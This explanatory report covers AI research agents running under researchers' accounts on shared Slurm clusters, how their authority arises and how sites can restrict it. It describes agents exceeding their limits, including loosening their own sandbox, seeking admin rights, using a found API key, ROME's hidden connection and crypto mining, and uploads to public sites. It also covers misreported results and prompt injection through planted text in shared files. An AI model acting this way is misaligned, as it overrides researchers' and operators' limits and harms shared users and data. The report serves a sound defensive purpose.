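# The authority AI research agents hold on shared GPU clusters

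## Jobs, accounts and the authority a program runs with

A research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. It edits code, submits programs to a cluster of computers, reads the results and decides what to run next. On a shared cluster, the agent usually works under a human researcher's account, so the operating system lets it do nearly everything the researcher is allowed to do. In computer science, a program's authority is the range of effects it can cause. An agent's authority on a cluster has four main sources: the scheduler, which starts programs on the machines; the permissions of Kubernetes, a system that some clusters use to run programs in containers; the driver software through which programs share a GPU; and the storage that every machine in the cluster can read.

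### The parts of a cluster, and one job

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that performs thousands of arithmetic operations at once. Training a neural network consists mostly of such operations. GPUs are expensive and few researchers keep one busy all day, so universities and laboratories pool them in clusters. Researchers connect to a cluster through a login node, a machine that all users share. UChicago SSCS, a computing service at the University of Chicago, tells its users to edit code, move small files and submit work there but not to train models, because a heavy program slows the machine for everybody. Training happens on the compute nodes, which hold the GPUs.

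The scheduler is the software that decides when and on which compute nodes a program runs. Slurm, an open-source scheduler for Linux clusters, does this with a central controller and a small service on every compute node, according to the *Quick Start User Guide* from SchedMD, the company behind Slurm. A job is a program submitted to the scheduler with a request for processors, memory, GPUs and time. Slurm groups the compute nodes into partitions, which work as queues, each with its own limits on job size and length and on who may use it.

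The files sit on shared file systems. At Michigan State University, according to ICER's *Cluster resources*, a user's home, research and scratch storage is the same on all nodes. Home is for personal files, research or project storage is for a group's shared work, and scratch is for large temporary output.

A researcher who wants to fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further on a new dataset) starts by writing a batch script on the login node. This is a text file whose opening lines list what the job requires and whose last lines start the training program. She submits the script to Slurm with the command `sbatch`, and the controller puts the job in a queue. When the job's turn comes and enough GPUs are free, the controller allocates a compute node, and the Slurm service on that node starts the script. Slurm does not automatically copy data to the node, so the program typically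 opens the dataset and the model's weights on the shared file system. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a file with the current state of the weights, to an output directory there. The job ends when the program finishes or its time runs out. The researcher can then find the last checkpoint in that directory from the login node, along with a text file of whatever the program printed.

Such a script specifies the machines a job needs in detail but barely specifies the files. NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre, gives its users a sample script that requests one node, four GPUs and ten minutes, and names the project account to charge. The script then starts the program with the path of one input file and one output directory. The scheduler grants or refuses the request for GPUs and time. The two paths are only text passed to the program, and nothing in the script prevents it from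 opening other files.

### What the agent adds

A research agent runs commands on the cluster in the researcher's place. A command-line program on the cluster sends the researcher's task, along with relevant files and output, to a language model, which often runs in a provider's cloud. The model replies with a command, and the program runs it and sends back the result. In *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, Harvard's Kempner Institute has researchers start the agent inside a small job with four processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory, a two-hour limit and no GPU, because the agent needs little more than a connection to its model. For training, the agent can submit another job, as a person would.

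Linux identifies a user by a number, the UID, and decides from that number and the user's groups whether a process may open a file. It makes no difference whether the user or the agent chose the command. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, which covers two clusters at the University of Southern California, says the agent's program runs under the user's account. LUMI's *AI agent guide*, written for users of a European supercomputer in Finland, says the same of every command the agent issues. NSF NCAR's *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the US atmospheric research centre, adds that the work draws on the user's allocation of computing time. All three centres hold the user responsible for what the agent does, or at least attribute it to the user's account, but this does not reduce any damage the agent causes.

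### Principal, permission and authority

A principal is the account whose authority the system checks when deciding whether to allow a request. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define it as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so as the unit of accountability. A permission is one form of allowed access; reading a file and writing to it are separate permissions. A researcher and an agent running under her account make decisions separately, but they are a single principal.

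*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses "permission" for what a program may do to an object directly, and "authority" for all the effects it can cause, including through other programs. In its example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, so Bob has the authority to read the file but not the permission. A cluster's scheduler plays Alice's role. An agent on a login node without GPUs has no direct access to any, but through Slurm it has authority over as many as the account's limits allow. An operator who looks only at file permissions will underestimate the agent's authority.

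Most of this authority is ambient. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the system allows or refuses the request according to the account the program runs under. A cluster job's ambient authority is therefore what it can do merely because of its account, without anyone having granted it that power for the task.

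Two Unix commands show that programs can work without all of the user's authority. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names and copies the first file to the second. `cp` must open the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might have named. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has the same result, but the user's shell opens both files first and passes `cat` two open handles. As Miller and Shapiro point out, `cat` also runs with all of the user's authority, but it could do this job with only the two handles. A batch script that gives a training program the path of a dataset follows the pattern of `cp`.

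Systems that keep a list of permitted users for each file grant access to whole accounts because each list must identify who or what has access, and administrators can keep track of people much more easily than processes that start and stop all day. Miller and colleagues knew of no such system that treated individual processes as separate parties. Some sites improve on this by opening an account for a particular program, but all runs of that program still share one set of permissions.

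This conflicts with the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in the same 1975 paper. Under this principle, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody has misused a privilege.

### The confused deputy

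In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes how Tymshare lost billing records because a program had too much authority. Tymshare sold time on its computers and offered customers a compiler. The staff wanted the compiler to collect statistics on its use, so they let it write files in its own directory, which also held the billing file. The compiler let users name a file for debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

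Hardy looks for a faulty line of code and finds none. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong when the compiler received its extra right. Checking for the billing file's name would not have helped much, since the same directory held other sensitive files. The compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

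His remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in a formal model that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different, so capabilities are more than another way of writing down the same permissions (*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*).

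Miller and colleagues define a deputy as a program that manages authority from several sources, and a confused deputy as one that somebody has manipulated into using that authority wrongly. An agent running under a researcher's account fits this description, except that its authority may all come from the account. Its instructions do not all come from the researcher, because the model also reads the text of the files it opens and the output of its jobs. As with the compiler, one party supplies the authorization and another can pick the target. Miller and colleagues do not claim that removing ambient authority would eliminate the confusion. A program that holds separate permissions but tries all of them on every request is still at risk.

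### What a job needs and what its account can reach

Suppose the fine-tuning job needs to read a dataset and the model's original weights, which can be stored together, write to one output directory, and use two GPUs for twelve hours. The account that runs the job might have the following access on a typical university cluster, although every row varies between sites.

| | The job needs | The account can reach |
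|---|---|---|
| Reading | One dataset | Home, scratch and the storage of every project the researcher belongs to |
| Writing | One output directory | Home, scratch and any project files the group may change |
| GPUs | Two | As many as the account's limits allow, through further jobs |
| Time | Twelve hours | Whatever remains of the allocation |
| Other jobs | None | The right to submit new ones and cancel the researcher's own |
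| Keys and logins | None | SSH keys, access tokens and saved logins in the home directory |
| Network | None, once the data are in place | Outbound connections, where compute nodes have them |

The agent has the access listed in the rows on files and keys because it runs under the researcher's account. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for monitoring agents on supercomputers, notes that a researcher with access to three projects gives her agent all three datasets at once, along with her SSH keys and her right to submit jobs. At the Kempner Institute, the agent's own login to its model provider is stored in the home directory and works on every node, and the compute nodes can make outbound connections. A single job has only the GPUs and hours it was submitted with, but Slurm's commands work anywhere in the cluster, according to SchedMD, so an agent can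 request another allocation from inside a running job.

Human researchers have always had this excess authority, and Li and colleagues concede that the arrangement works reasonably well for human-driven batch computing. A researcher with full access to four project directories mostly leaves three of them alone, out of habit and because she knows whose they are. An agent with the same permissions can do harm there by issuing a command she would not have issued, whether by mistake, because somebody has steered it, or in pursuit of its task.

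### Mistakes, planted text and overreach

NERSC says language models commonly confuse home, scratch and project storage on its systems. An agent that makes this mistake in a delete command could remove a group's data instead of temporary output. USC CARC warns that one wrong command can affect far more people than the user who started the agent, since thousands of people work on the same file systems. LUMI's file systems have no backup. People also delete the wrong directory, but NERSC is concerned that an unrestricted agent can do accidental damage much faster than a human can intervene.

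Attackers can also plant instructions in text that an agent will read. This is called prompt injection, and it works because language models do not reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in the material they read. On shared storage, an attacker can leave such text in the header of a data file, a log, or a temporary directory on a node that two users' jobs share. Li and colleagues call the result a hijacked authorized agent. The agent does not need to break in anywhere, because its account already has access to everything the attacker wants. It can then send the data out through the encrypted connection to the model's provider, which it needs for its ordinary work.

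The evidence for this comes from trials rather than from counts of incidents on working clusters. Li and colleagues tested their defence against four classes of attack they had implemented themselves. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, describes his own company's product, so his claims about its protection call for some caution. But his trial also gives some evidence that agents can obey planted text, since sixteen agents running on a real model made 24 attempts to launch jobs in response to planted instructions.

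An agent can also exceed its instructions without anyone directing it to, if doing so would help with the task. If the researcher asks for a higher test score using two GPUs, the agent might submit ten more jobs on the group's allocation, or train on the test questions because they are in a colleague's readable directory. Miller and Shapiro raised an early version of this worry in 2003, when they observed that the card game Solitaire runs with all of its user's authority and could search her email for something to sell without breaking any of the system's rules. Li and colleagues leave malicious agents aside because, they argue, authentication and authorization already block them. That seems right for an agent with a narrow account of its own, but wrong for one that runs as the researcher, because the system lets it do anything she is authorized to do.

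The same limits help against all three dangers, but not equally. A job that can write to only one directory cannot delete the project's data, whatever the reason for the attempt. NERSC recommends a mode in which the agent can change files only inside its working directory but can read whatever the user can read. This prevents most accidental deletions, but a planted instruction could still lead the agent to send out any file it can read. Backups likewise help with deletion but not disclosure.

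Overreach is the hardest thing for a limit to stop, because an agent that fails one way may try another. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished features that prevent mistakes from features that provide protection, and thought it an error to call a system secure if it had only features of the first kind. A setting in a configuration file that the agent's own account can edit guards only against mistakes. A rule that the kernel or the scheduler enforces can hold even against an agent that looks for a way around it, provided the agent's account cannot change the rule.

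An agent can also do harm with only the access its job needs. Limited to one dataset, one directory, two GPUs and twelve hours, it can still save a worthless checkpoint and describe it as good. Metere reports that in his own trials agents accidentally ran permitted jobs that computed the wrong thing, and accidentally misreported results that were right.

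## What agents do on shared clusters

In July 2026, about one in five users of a research cluster at Harvard ran coding agents, and those users submitted more than half of the cluster's jobs. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot act as research agents when researchers use them to run experiments. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen et al., 2026) compares what these agents did with what people did on the same machines.

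### The Harvard measurement

FAS Research Computing (FASRC) runs the cluster, which has more than 1,740 compute nodes, 122,000 processor cores and 2,000 GPUs. Between 7 July and 1 August 2026, 1,611 users submitted 7,088,836 jobs, which used 35.7 million CPU-hours and 724,120 GPU-hours. Users running coding agents were 19.5% of those observed, but they submitted 55.8% of the jobs and used 42.7% of the GPU-hours and 29.1% of the CPU-hours. On average, each of them submitted about five times as many jobs and used about three times as many GPU-hours as a user without an agent.

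Zheng and colleagues combined Slurm data on jobs, allocations and GPU use with records from two monitors on the login nodes. One saved a full snapshot every five minutes. The other, a lighter monitor, read the list of running programs five times a second, and they could use its records to reconstruct a session command by command.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Commands per minute (median) | 3.53 | 0.17 |
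| Jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Gap after cancelling a job (median) | 3.2 minutes | 32.5 minutes |
| Time to resubmit after checking and editing (median) | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| Jobs that finish within one minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Length of a job (median) | 193 seconds | 278 seconds |
| Scheduler queries per submitted job | 3.18 | 1.87 |
| Jobs sent to the test partition | 1.07% | 0.29% |

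The agents worked by trial and error, submitting a short job to test a script, reading the first output, cancelling the job, changing something and submitting again. They were faster than people mainly at small repairs. Agents finished 37.5% of their rounds of submitting, checking and resubmitting within ten minutes, compared with 24.7% for people, but the shares finished within three hours were almost equal. Agents were also careful about errors they had just seen. When a job ran out of memory, they resubmitted it with the same memory request 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. But agents forgot between sessions. Among agent users whose jobs failed, 57% had at least one failure that recurred in the same way on a separate occasion.

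This way of working adds load to the parts of the cluster that everyone shares. Some agents polled Slurm in a loop to check whether a job had finished, and among the heaviest users, agents made up to 14 times as many queries per job as people did. Agents also walked through directory trees 7.9 times as often per user. One agent searching a large tree can slow a shared file system for everyone else, because such systems limit how much a user may store but hardly limit how often a user may list directories. The agents needed no special permission for this, because an ordinary account can query the scheduler and list directories, though few people would do so thousands of times a day.

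What an agent does on a shared cluster depends largely on how the researcher sets it up. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had a single agent improve the design of an image-recognition model on a shared Slurm cluster for about ten weeks. It submitted roughly 150 jobs, which used about 2,400 GPU-hours, and the median substantial run lasted two and a half hours. They told the agent to run one experiment at a time and to stop working once it had submitted a job, and a small script woke it when the job ended. An agent that follows such instructions puts little load on the scheduler, but its account would have let it submit more jobs and poll for their results. In early runs, the agent also misread queued jobs as running ones until the researchers simplified the scheduler's output.

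### Users with agents, or the agents themselves

In their abstract, Zheng and colleagues attribute 55.8% of submissions and 42.7% of GPU-hours to users who run coding agents. Elsewhere, they attribute the same shares to the agents themselves. These claims differ because a researcher who uses an agent also submits jobs by hand.

The 19.5% must be a share of users, because the agents have no accounts of their own. The method is less clear about jobs. Zheng and colleagues explain how they decide whether an agent or a person started a program on a login node, but not how they attribute a job, or the GPU-hours it used, to one or the other. They may have matched each job to the command that submitted it. Since they don't describe that step, it is safer to follow the abstract's wording, which makes 42.7% the most that the agents they detected could have used.

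Another of their figures implies a much smaller share for the agents. They put the agents' presence on the test partition, a queue for short trial jobs, at 2.285 times the agents' presence on the whole cluster. If *p* is the agents' share of all jobs, the percentages in the table make this ratio

1.07 / (1.07*p* + 0.29(1 − *p*)),

which equals 2.285 when *p* is about 0.23. With *p* at 0.558, the ratio would be only about 1.5. Possibly agents submitted 23% of the jobs themselves, and their users' manual submissions make up the rest of the 55.8%. But the gap could also come from the counting. Slurm accepts job arrays, in which one command submits many similar jobs, and Zheng and colleagues count an array once as a submission but task by task as jobs. Either way, nobody should quote 55.8% as the share of work that agents started on their own.

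Zheng and colleagues name two limitations. First, agent users and other users are different populations, so some of the differences may come from the people. For example, a researcher with many experiments to run has more reason to adopt an agent. Following the same users before and after they adopted agents would help to separate the two effects. Second, the monitor samples at fixed intervals, so it misses programs that start and finish between samples. They expect this not to bias the results, which may be optimistic. Agents tend to use commands that read a few lines of a file and finish almost at once, while people tend to use text editors that stay open for minutes, so the monitor probably missed more of the agents' activity. If so, the true gap in command rates is wider than the measured factor of 20.8.

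### Telling an agent from its user

Agents and people at Harvard use the same accounts, so Zheng and colleagues had to infer who had issued each command. Linux records which process started which. They followed that chain upwards from each command and looked for an agent's harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the operating system. If they found one, they labelled the command as the agent's. If the chain led to an interactive terminal with no agent above it, they labelled the command as a person's. They excluded all other commands.

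This works well for an agent that someone starts on a login node from a well-known product. It works less well in several other arrangements:

- An agent on the researcher's laptop can send single commands to the cluster over SSH, which may leave neither a harness nor an interactive terminal in the chain.
- An agent inside a compute job, the arrangement that the Kempner Institute recommends, runs where the login-node monitor cannot see it.
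- A laboratory's home-made harness may be missing from the list of known ones.
- A background program that outlives its agent gets a new parent process, so the link is lost unless an earlier sample caught it.

All four gaps cause agents to be missed, so the true proportion of users with agents was probably above 19.5%. Ancestry also identifies only the program that issued a command, so a script counts as the researcher's or the agent's depending on which of them submitted it, even if the other composed it.

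An ordinary operator has less information than Zheng and colleagues had, because few clusters sample their process tables five times a second. Slurm records a job under the researcher's account whether she or her agent submitted it. An operator who finds ten thousand short jobs in the queue therefore cannot tell from the account name whether the researcher planned them or her agent is stuck in a loop. Suspending the account stops the agent but also locks out the researcher, and a limit low enough to restrain the agent restrains her too. Zheng and colleagues faced the same difficulty in considering how to limit the rate of file-system requests. Each command runs in a new process and one user may run several agents, so neither the process nor the account is the right unit to limit. They argue that clusters should treat agents as principals in their own right. Giving agents separate accounts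 is one way to begin.

### Weakened safeguards and exposed keys

Some of the Harvard agents responded to an obstacle by removing a safeguard. After a permission error, a failed security check or a missing package, they opened files to every user, turned off security certificate checks, ran downloaded scripts without inspecting them, or retried a command with administrator rights. Some loosened their own sandbox, the restricted environment in which the harness runs their commands. Agents also ran computations on login nodes, used the test partition for full-scale work, and updated the timestamps of old files so that the automatic cleanup of scratch storage would not delete them. One agent started a server that exposed the cluster to the public internet without a password.

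Zheng and colleagues give no counts for most of these actions and no comparable figures for people, who also make files readable by everyone to get past permission errors. The cases therefore show that agents do such things, but not whether they do them more often than people do. Nearly all of the actions fell within the account's ambient authority. For example, a file's owner may open it to everyone, and any user may start a program on a login node. The exceptions are the attempts to gain administrator rights, which an ordinary account lacks and the system should refuse to grant.

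Zheng and colleagues found that agents ran `rm -f`, which deletes files without asking for confirmation, 23,655 times under 235 accounts, or about 101 times per user. People ran it 5,458 times under 306 accounts, or about 18 times per user. Since agents issue commands about twenty times as fast, they may well delete no more often per command than people do, and most deletions on a cluster are harmless tidying. A more worrying command deletes a whole directory whose name is stored in a script variable. In 3.5% of its uses the variable was empty, so the command targeted the root of the file system. The usual Linux version of `rm` refuses to delete the root by default, and Zheng and colleagues do not report that anyone lost data.

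Agents can also give strangers their authority by leaking API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services. Zheng and colleagues counted 127 exposed keys in about three weeks. On a login node, other users can often read the full text of a running command, including any key in it, and the key may remain afterwards in the command history or a log on shared storage. A different agent might then use it. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a model that, when given a routine question about earnings in a Californian county, searched public code repositories, found an exposed key and used it without authorization. The same can happen on a cluster without anyone breaking into an account, because ordinary accounts have enough access both to leak a key and to find one.

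The Harvard data also show where planted instructions could enter. Of the agent users, 77.2% had agents that fetched something from outside the cluster, 58.1% had agents that copied code or installed packages, and only 15.6% had agents that searched the web. A malicious instruction is therefore more likely to arrive in a package's documentation or setup script than in a search result. Third-party agent extensions, which 16.3% of agent users ran, have the user's full access to projects and job submission. These percentages measure exposure, and actual attacks may be far fewer.

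### Thirty thousand agents on one platform

AI companies use agents on a much larger scale than university clusters do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. By comparison, the Harvard cluster had 1,611 users in total over nearly four weeks.

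Anthropic sends every action of these agents through an automated monitor before it takes effect. In August the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Raj also reports in *AI is now building AI* that a second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. These figures come from Anthropic and do not show how many blocked actions were dangerous, how many dangerous ones the monitor missed, or which accounts the agents run under.

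A low blocking rate is somewhat reassuring, but with a billion decisions a month, a monitor that missed a harmful action once in every ten million decisions would let about a hundred through each month. People see only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, so the damage each action could do would depend on the agent's authority.

### Incidents involving cluster resources

The mildest documented case comes from the ten-week experiment with a single agent. Safdar and Saadeldin had forbidden the agent to train models on the login node, but it tried to early in the experiment. Their appendix lists two attempts in one passage and one in another. They then installed a script that rejected training commands outside a Slurm job, and they list the problem as fixed. Excess authority was part of the cause, because the account could start any program on the login node and only a sentence in the agent's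 instructions prohibited training there. The script is a firmer barrier, but an agent that can edit it or start training another way could still get past it.

A more serious case involved ROME, a coding agent that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and receives rewards for success. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the system that created the agent's sandboxes and allocated computing resources to them. During training, the agent opened a hidden connection from a cloud machine to an outside computer and mined cryptocurrency on GPUs reserved for training. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* quotes the team's explanation that no prompt had requested these actions and that they were "instrumental side effects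 of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". The team discovered the problem when the company's firewall flagged strange traffic from the training servers, according to heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training*. The team then tightened the model's restrictions, as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports.

ROME's behaviour seems to have come from its training, but it was possible because the agent had more authority than it needed. The agent mainly wrote and repaired software, which rarely requires a GPU and requires network access to only a few known addresses. A sandbox with no GPU and a short list of permitted addresses would have prevented both the mining and the hidden connection, whatever the model had learned to attempt. The team described the behaviour as outside the intended sandbox, so it had evidently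 planned tighter limits than it enforced.

At OpenAI, models in training used an internal software repository as a message board. They were working on separate training examples and left one another requests and replies about missing input files. They never recovered the files, but according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, they read each other's notes and used them to improve their own answers. OpenAI thinks such exchanges can increase an agent's effective computing power, because the agent benefits from work done with another's allocation. The models had more authority than they needed, since they could write to the repository and fetching software requires only read access. OpenAI cautions that the incidents it disclosed are individual cases and don't show how often its models behave this way.

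In another of OpenAI's cases, several agents working together on a spreadsheet could not open one another's local files, so they uploaded the workbook to a public website and downloaded it from there. OpenAI partly blamed a misconfigured file system, which it repaired. It later switched off live internet access during training. The agents had lacked access to files they needed while having too much access to the network. Repairing the file system alone would have removed their reason for the upload, but they could still have made it. Without that repair, cutting off the network would have prevented the upload but left them unable to do the work.

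## What a Slurm job inherits, and separate accounts for agents

A job on a Slurm cluster gets most of its authority from the UID of the account that submitted it. Slurm limits the job's processors, memory, GPUs and time, while the kernel uses the UID to decide which files the job may open and which other programs it may stop. A sandbox around the agent does not change the job's authority, because the job starts outside the sandbox, usually on another machine. If the agent has its own account, its jobs run under a different UID and do not have the researcher's private access.

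### From `sbatch` to a running process

When the agent submits the fine-tuning job with `sbatch`, the command turns the script's options into a request and sends it to the controller with a credential that contains the user's UID and group number. The controller runs on a different machine and cannot inspect the process that called `sbatch`, so it relies on the credential to identify the user.

By default, a service named MUNGE creates the credential. The MUNGE service on the login node gets the caller's UID from the kernel and seals it in a short message with a secret key. The MUNGE service on the controller uses the same key to verify the message. The credential typically expires after 300 seconds, according to SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the manual for Slurm's main configuration file. Slurm 23.11 added its own plugin, `auth/slurm`, which does the same work without MUNGE, according to SchedMD's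 *Authentication Plugins*. Both methods identify only the account, so they don't show whether the researcher or her agent issued the command.

The controller then processes the request in the order listed in SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide*. It first runs any submission plugins the site has installed, which can change the request. It then checks that the user may use the requested partition and that the job fits within the user's limits. If the job has the highest priority, the controller immediately tries to find nodes for it. Otherwise the job waits in the queue.

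The limits come from two kinds of record. An association links a user to a Slurm account, which is a budget that jobs draw on, not a login. A quality of service, or QOS, is a named set of limits and a priority that a job runs under. Slurm applies these records only if an administrator has switched on enforcement. The setting `associations` makes Slurm refuse jobs from users without an association, `limits` enforces the caps on job size and running time, and `qos` requires every job to have a valid QOS. Without enforcement, Slurm will start a job with eight GPUs even if the recorded limit is two.

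When nodes become free, `slurmd`, the Slurm service on each compute node, starts a helper process for the job. `slurmd` runs as root, the administrator account, because it must start programs for every user. The helper puts the job under process tracking, changes its UID to the researcher's, sets up the output files and environment variables, and starts the script. From then on, the kernel treats the script like any program the researcher started by hand.

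The script can start more programs with `srun`, for example to train on several nodes at once. The controller issues a signed credential that lists the resources for these programs, and `slurmd` checks the signature before starting them. They must run under the same UID as the original job. According to SchedMD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they also receive the environment variables that were set when the script called `srun`. An API key in one of those variables therefore reaches every training process, even if the training doesn't need it. If Slurm is configured to save batch jobs' environment variables in its accounting database, the key also remains there after the job ends.

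### One key for every machine

Both authentication methods depend on a secret key that the controller, compute nodes and login nodes all need to access. The same key creates and verifies credentials, so a program that can read it can produce a valid credential for any UID, including root's. An ordinary account cannot read the key file, so an agent running as the researcher can obtain credentials only for her UID.

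SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* warns that users with root access on a workstation that submits jobs could read the key and run jobs as root on the cluster. The cluster is therefore only as secure as the least protected machine with a copy of the key. In the mailing-list thread *Submitting from an untrusted node*, Schuppner (2024) concluded that workstations under users' physical control should not submit jobs directly. A reply suggested connecting to a login node over SSH and running `sbatch` there, which keeps the key off the workstation.

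This matters more with agents, because many researchers have administrator rights on their own computers, and an agent running there may be able to use them. Attempts to run commands with those rights, like the Harvard agents' attempts, could succeed on such a computer. An agent with root access to a laptop, virtual machine or workstation should therefore submit its jobs through a login node, and its own machine should have no copy of the key.

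Since version 24.05, `auth/slurm` has accepted a file with several keys, each with an optional expiry date, so administrators can replace a key without restarting the whole cluster at once. Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen one is useful, but every host still needs the current key. Slurm can also accept web tokens from client programs, and the key that signs these tokens can stay on the controller.

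### What Slurm limits and what it leaves to the UID

| | What sets the limit | Effect on the fine-tuning job |
|---|---|---|
| Processors and memory | Slurm, if the site confines jobs | The job stays within its request |
| GPUs | Slurm, if the site restricts devices | The job can open only its two GPUs |
| Time | Slurm | The job ends after twelve hours |
| Files | UID and groups | The job can open whatever the researcher can |
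| Network | The site's firewall, if any | Slurm adds no restriction |
| The user's other jobs | UID | The job can cancel them |
| New jobs | Limits on the user or Slurm account | The job can submit more |

Slurm enforces the first two rows through control groups, a Linux feature that caps the resources a set of processes can use together. Slurm normally sets an environment variable listing the GPUs a job may use, but a program can ignore it. If the site also restricts device access, the kernel blocks the job from opening any GPU outside its allocation.

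When the job reaches its twelve-hour time limit, `slurmd` signals its processes to stop, waits briefly and then kills any that remain. But the job can submit another job before it ends, so the limit doesn't restrict the agent. Purdue RCAC's *Using AI Agents on Gilbreth*, written for a GPU cluster at Purdue University, warns agents that a loop of resubmissions can exhaust an allocation quickly.

Some sites set limits only after one user has filled the cluster. *Analyzing the HCP Datasets using GPUs* (2019) describes a campus cluster that moved to Slurm without balanced usage policies and was then flooded with jobs from a single brain-imaging analysis. The operators then capped each user at about 15% of the cluster's computing resources and 30% of its memory. They explained that small support teams often lack the experience and time to set up every policy they want. Slurm can also limit how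 many of one user's waiting jobs it considers when it fills gaps in the schedule, which stops one user's queue from crowding out everyone else's. According to SchedMD, Slurm sets no such limit by default.

### Separating users from one another

Several settings limit what a job can see or reach outside its own account. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center has combined them with its own software so that each user seems to have a private cluster. Prout, Reuther and colleagues argue in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) that operators must build this separation into the system because nearly every user writes code and few are trained to write it securely. The same reasoning applies to agents, which write much more code than people can check.

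Lincoln Laboratory changes a Linux mount option, `hidepid`, so that users can list only their own running programs. This would hide any API key in an agent's command from other users. By default, Slurm shows everyone's jobs to everyone, and a job's name, command and directory can all contain private information. The `PrivateData` setting hides them. HPC Wiki's *Cluster Data Privacy (Admin Guide)* recommends applying it to accounts, users, usage, jobs and events. Hiding other users' jobs also makes it harder to plant instructions for an agent that reads the queue, because a job's name is free text. The setting does not hide everything. *QoS are not filterd based on accounting, privatedata* (Okawa, 2024) reports that users could still see every quality of service on a cluster with eight kinds of information hidden.

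A user may also be able to log in to a compute node over SSH and run programs there outside any job. Slurm does not prevent this by default, but SchedMD supplies a login module, `pam_slurm_adopt`, that refuses users who have no job on the node. SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt* explains that the module places each accepted session inside the user's job, so the session is subject to the job's limits and ends when the job does. Blocking users without jobs is not enough. Ratnasamy (2026), in *pam_slurm_adopt*, described a cluster that did this, but where a user with a job could log in, use more memory than the job had, and stay connected after it ended. Cloud customers may have to install the module themselves. The cloud company CoreWeave does not configure it in its Slurm product, where compute nodes have accepted SSH logins by default since version 8.0.

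The strictest of these measures is to stop users from sharing nodes. At Lincoln Laboratory, once a user's job starts on a node, only that user's other jobs may join it. The laboratory preferred this to reserving a node for each job, which wastes capacity when a user runs many small jobs. A job that exhausts a node's memory can then bring down only its owner's work. *LLload* (2024), which describes the laboratory's monitoring tool, reports that the cluster took some time to regain the efficiency it had with shared nodes.

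Agents make this trade-off harder because their jobs are short. On a node with four GPUs, an agent testing a script on one GPU keeps other users off the other three. Lincoln Laboratory addresses a related problem, the load on the scheduler, by managing all of a user's tasks on a node as one Slurm task. *Node-Based Job Scheduling for Large Scale Simulations of Short Running Jobs* (Byun, Arcand and colleagues, 2021) reports scheduler performance up to 100 times faster than on other leading systems. That figure comes from large batches of short simulations submitted together. An agent that waits for each result before choosing the next job would probably benefit less.

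Exclusive use of a node can also make a job faster. *Performance vs Portability in Heterogeneous HPC Environments* (2026) reports a test in which the same computation took 1.5 times as long without exclusive allocation. One possible reason is that Slurm had assigned pairs of virtual processors that shared a physical core, so the result may not apply to other clusters.

Lincoln Laboratory also restricts files and network connections. Two patches to the Linux kernel prevent users from making a file accessible to everyone on the system, as some of the Harvard agents did after permission errors. A firewall allows a new connection between programs only if both run as the same user or the connecting user belongs to the group set for the receiving program. *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (2016) describes the original rules, which exempt system services. If an agent starts a server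 without a password, the firewall keeps other users from connecting to it.

Prout and colleagues support their design with operating experience rather than measurements. Their most concrete evidence is a Slurm vulnerability, CVE-2020-27746. When it became public, the laboratory was already protected because it hid users' processes from one another. They report that accidental leaks between users are much less likely, but describe no attempt to defeat the separation. They also list remaining gaps: file names in shared temporary directories, one type of local socket, and direct traffic on the high-speed network that bypasses the firewall. The separation adds some bureaucracy, since staff must approve every group that shares data.

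According to Prout and colleagues, these measures confine the damage from misbehaving code to the account of the user who ran it. When an agent runs under a researcher's UID, that account contains all her projects, keys and jobs, so the measures protect other users from the agent but do not protect her.

### A sandbox covers only the node where the agent runs

Many researchers run their agents in a sandbox. *Using coding agents on Alps*, from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), gives an example built with a tool named bubblewrap. This sandbox makes the file system read-only except for the working directory, one output directory and a private temporary directory, and it shows the agent an empty directory in place of the researcher's SSH keys. Bubblewrap does this with Linux namespaces, kernel features that give a process its own view of files, processes or the network. Every program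 the agent starts inside the sandbox inherits that view.

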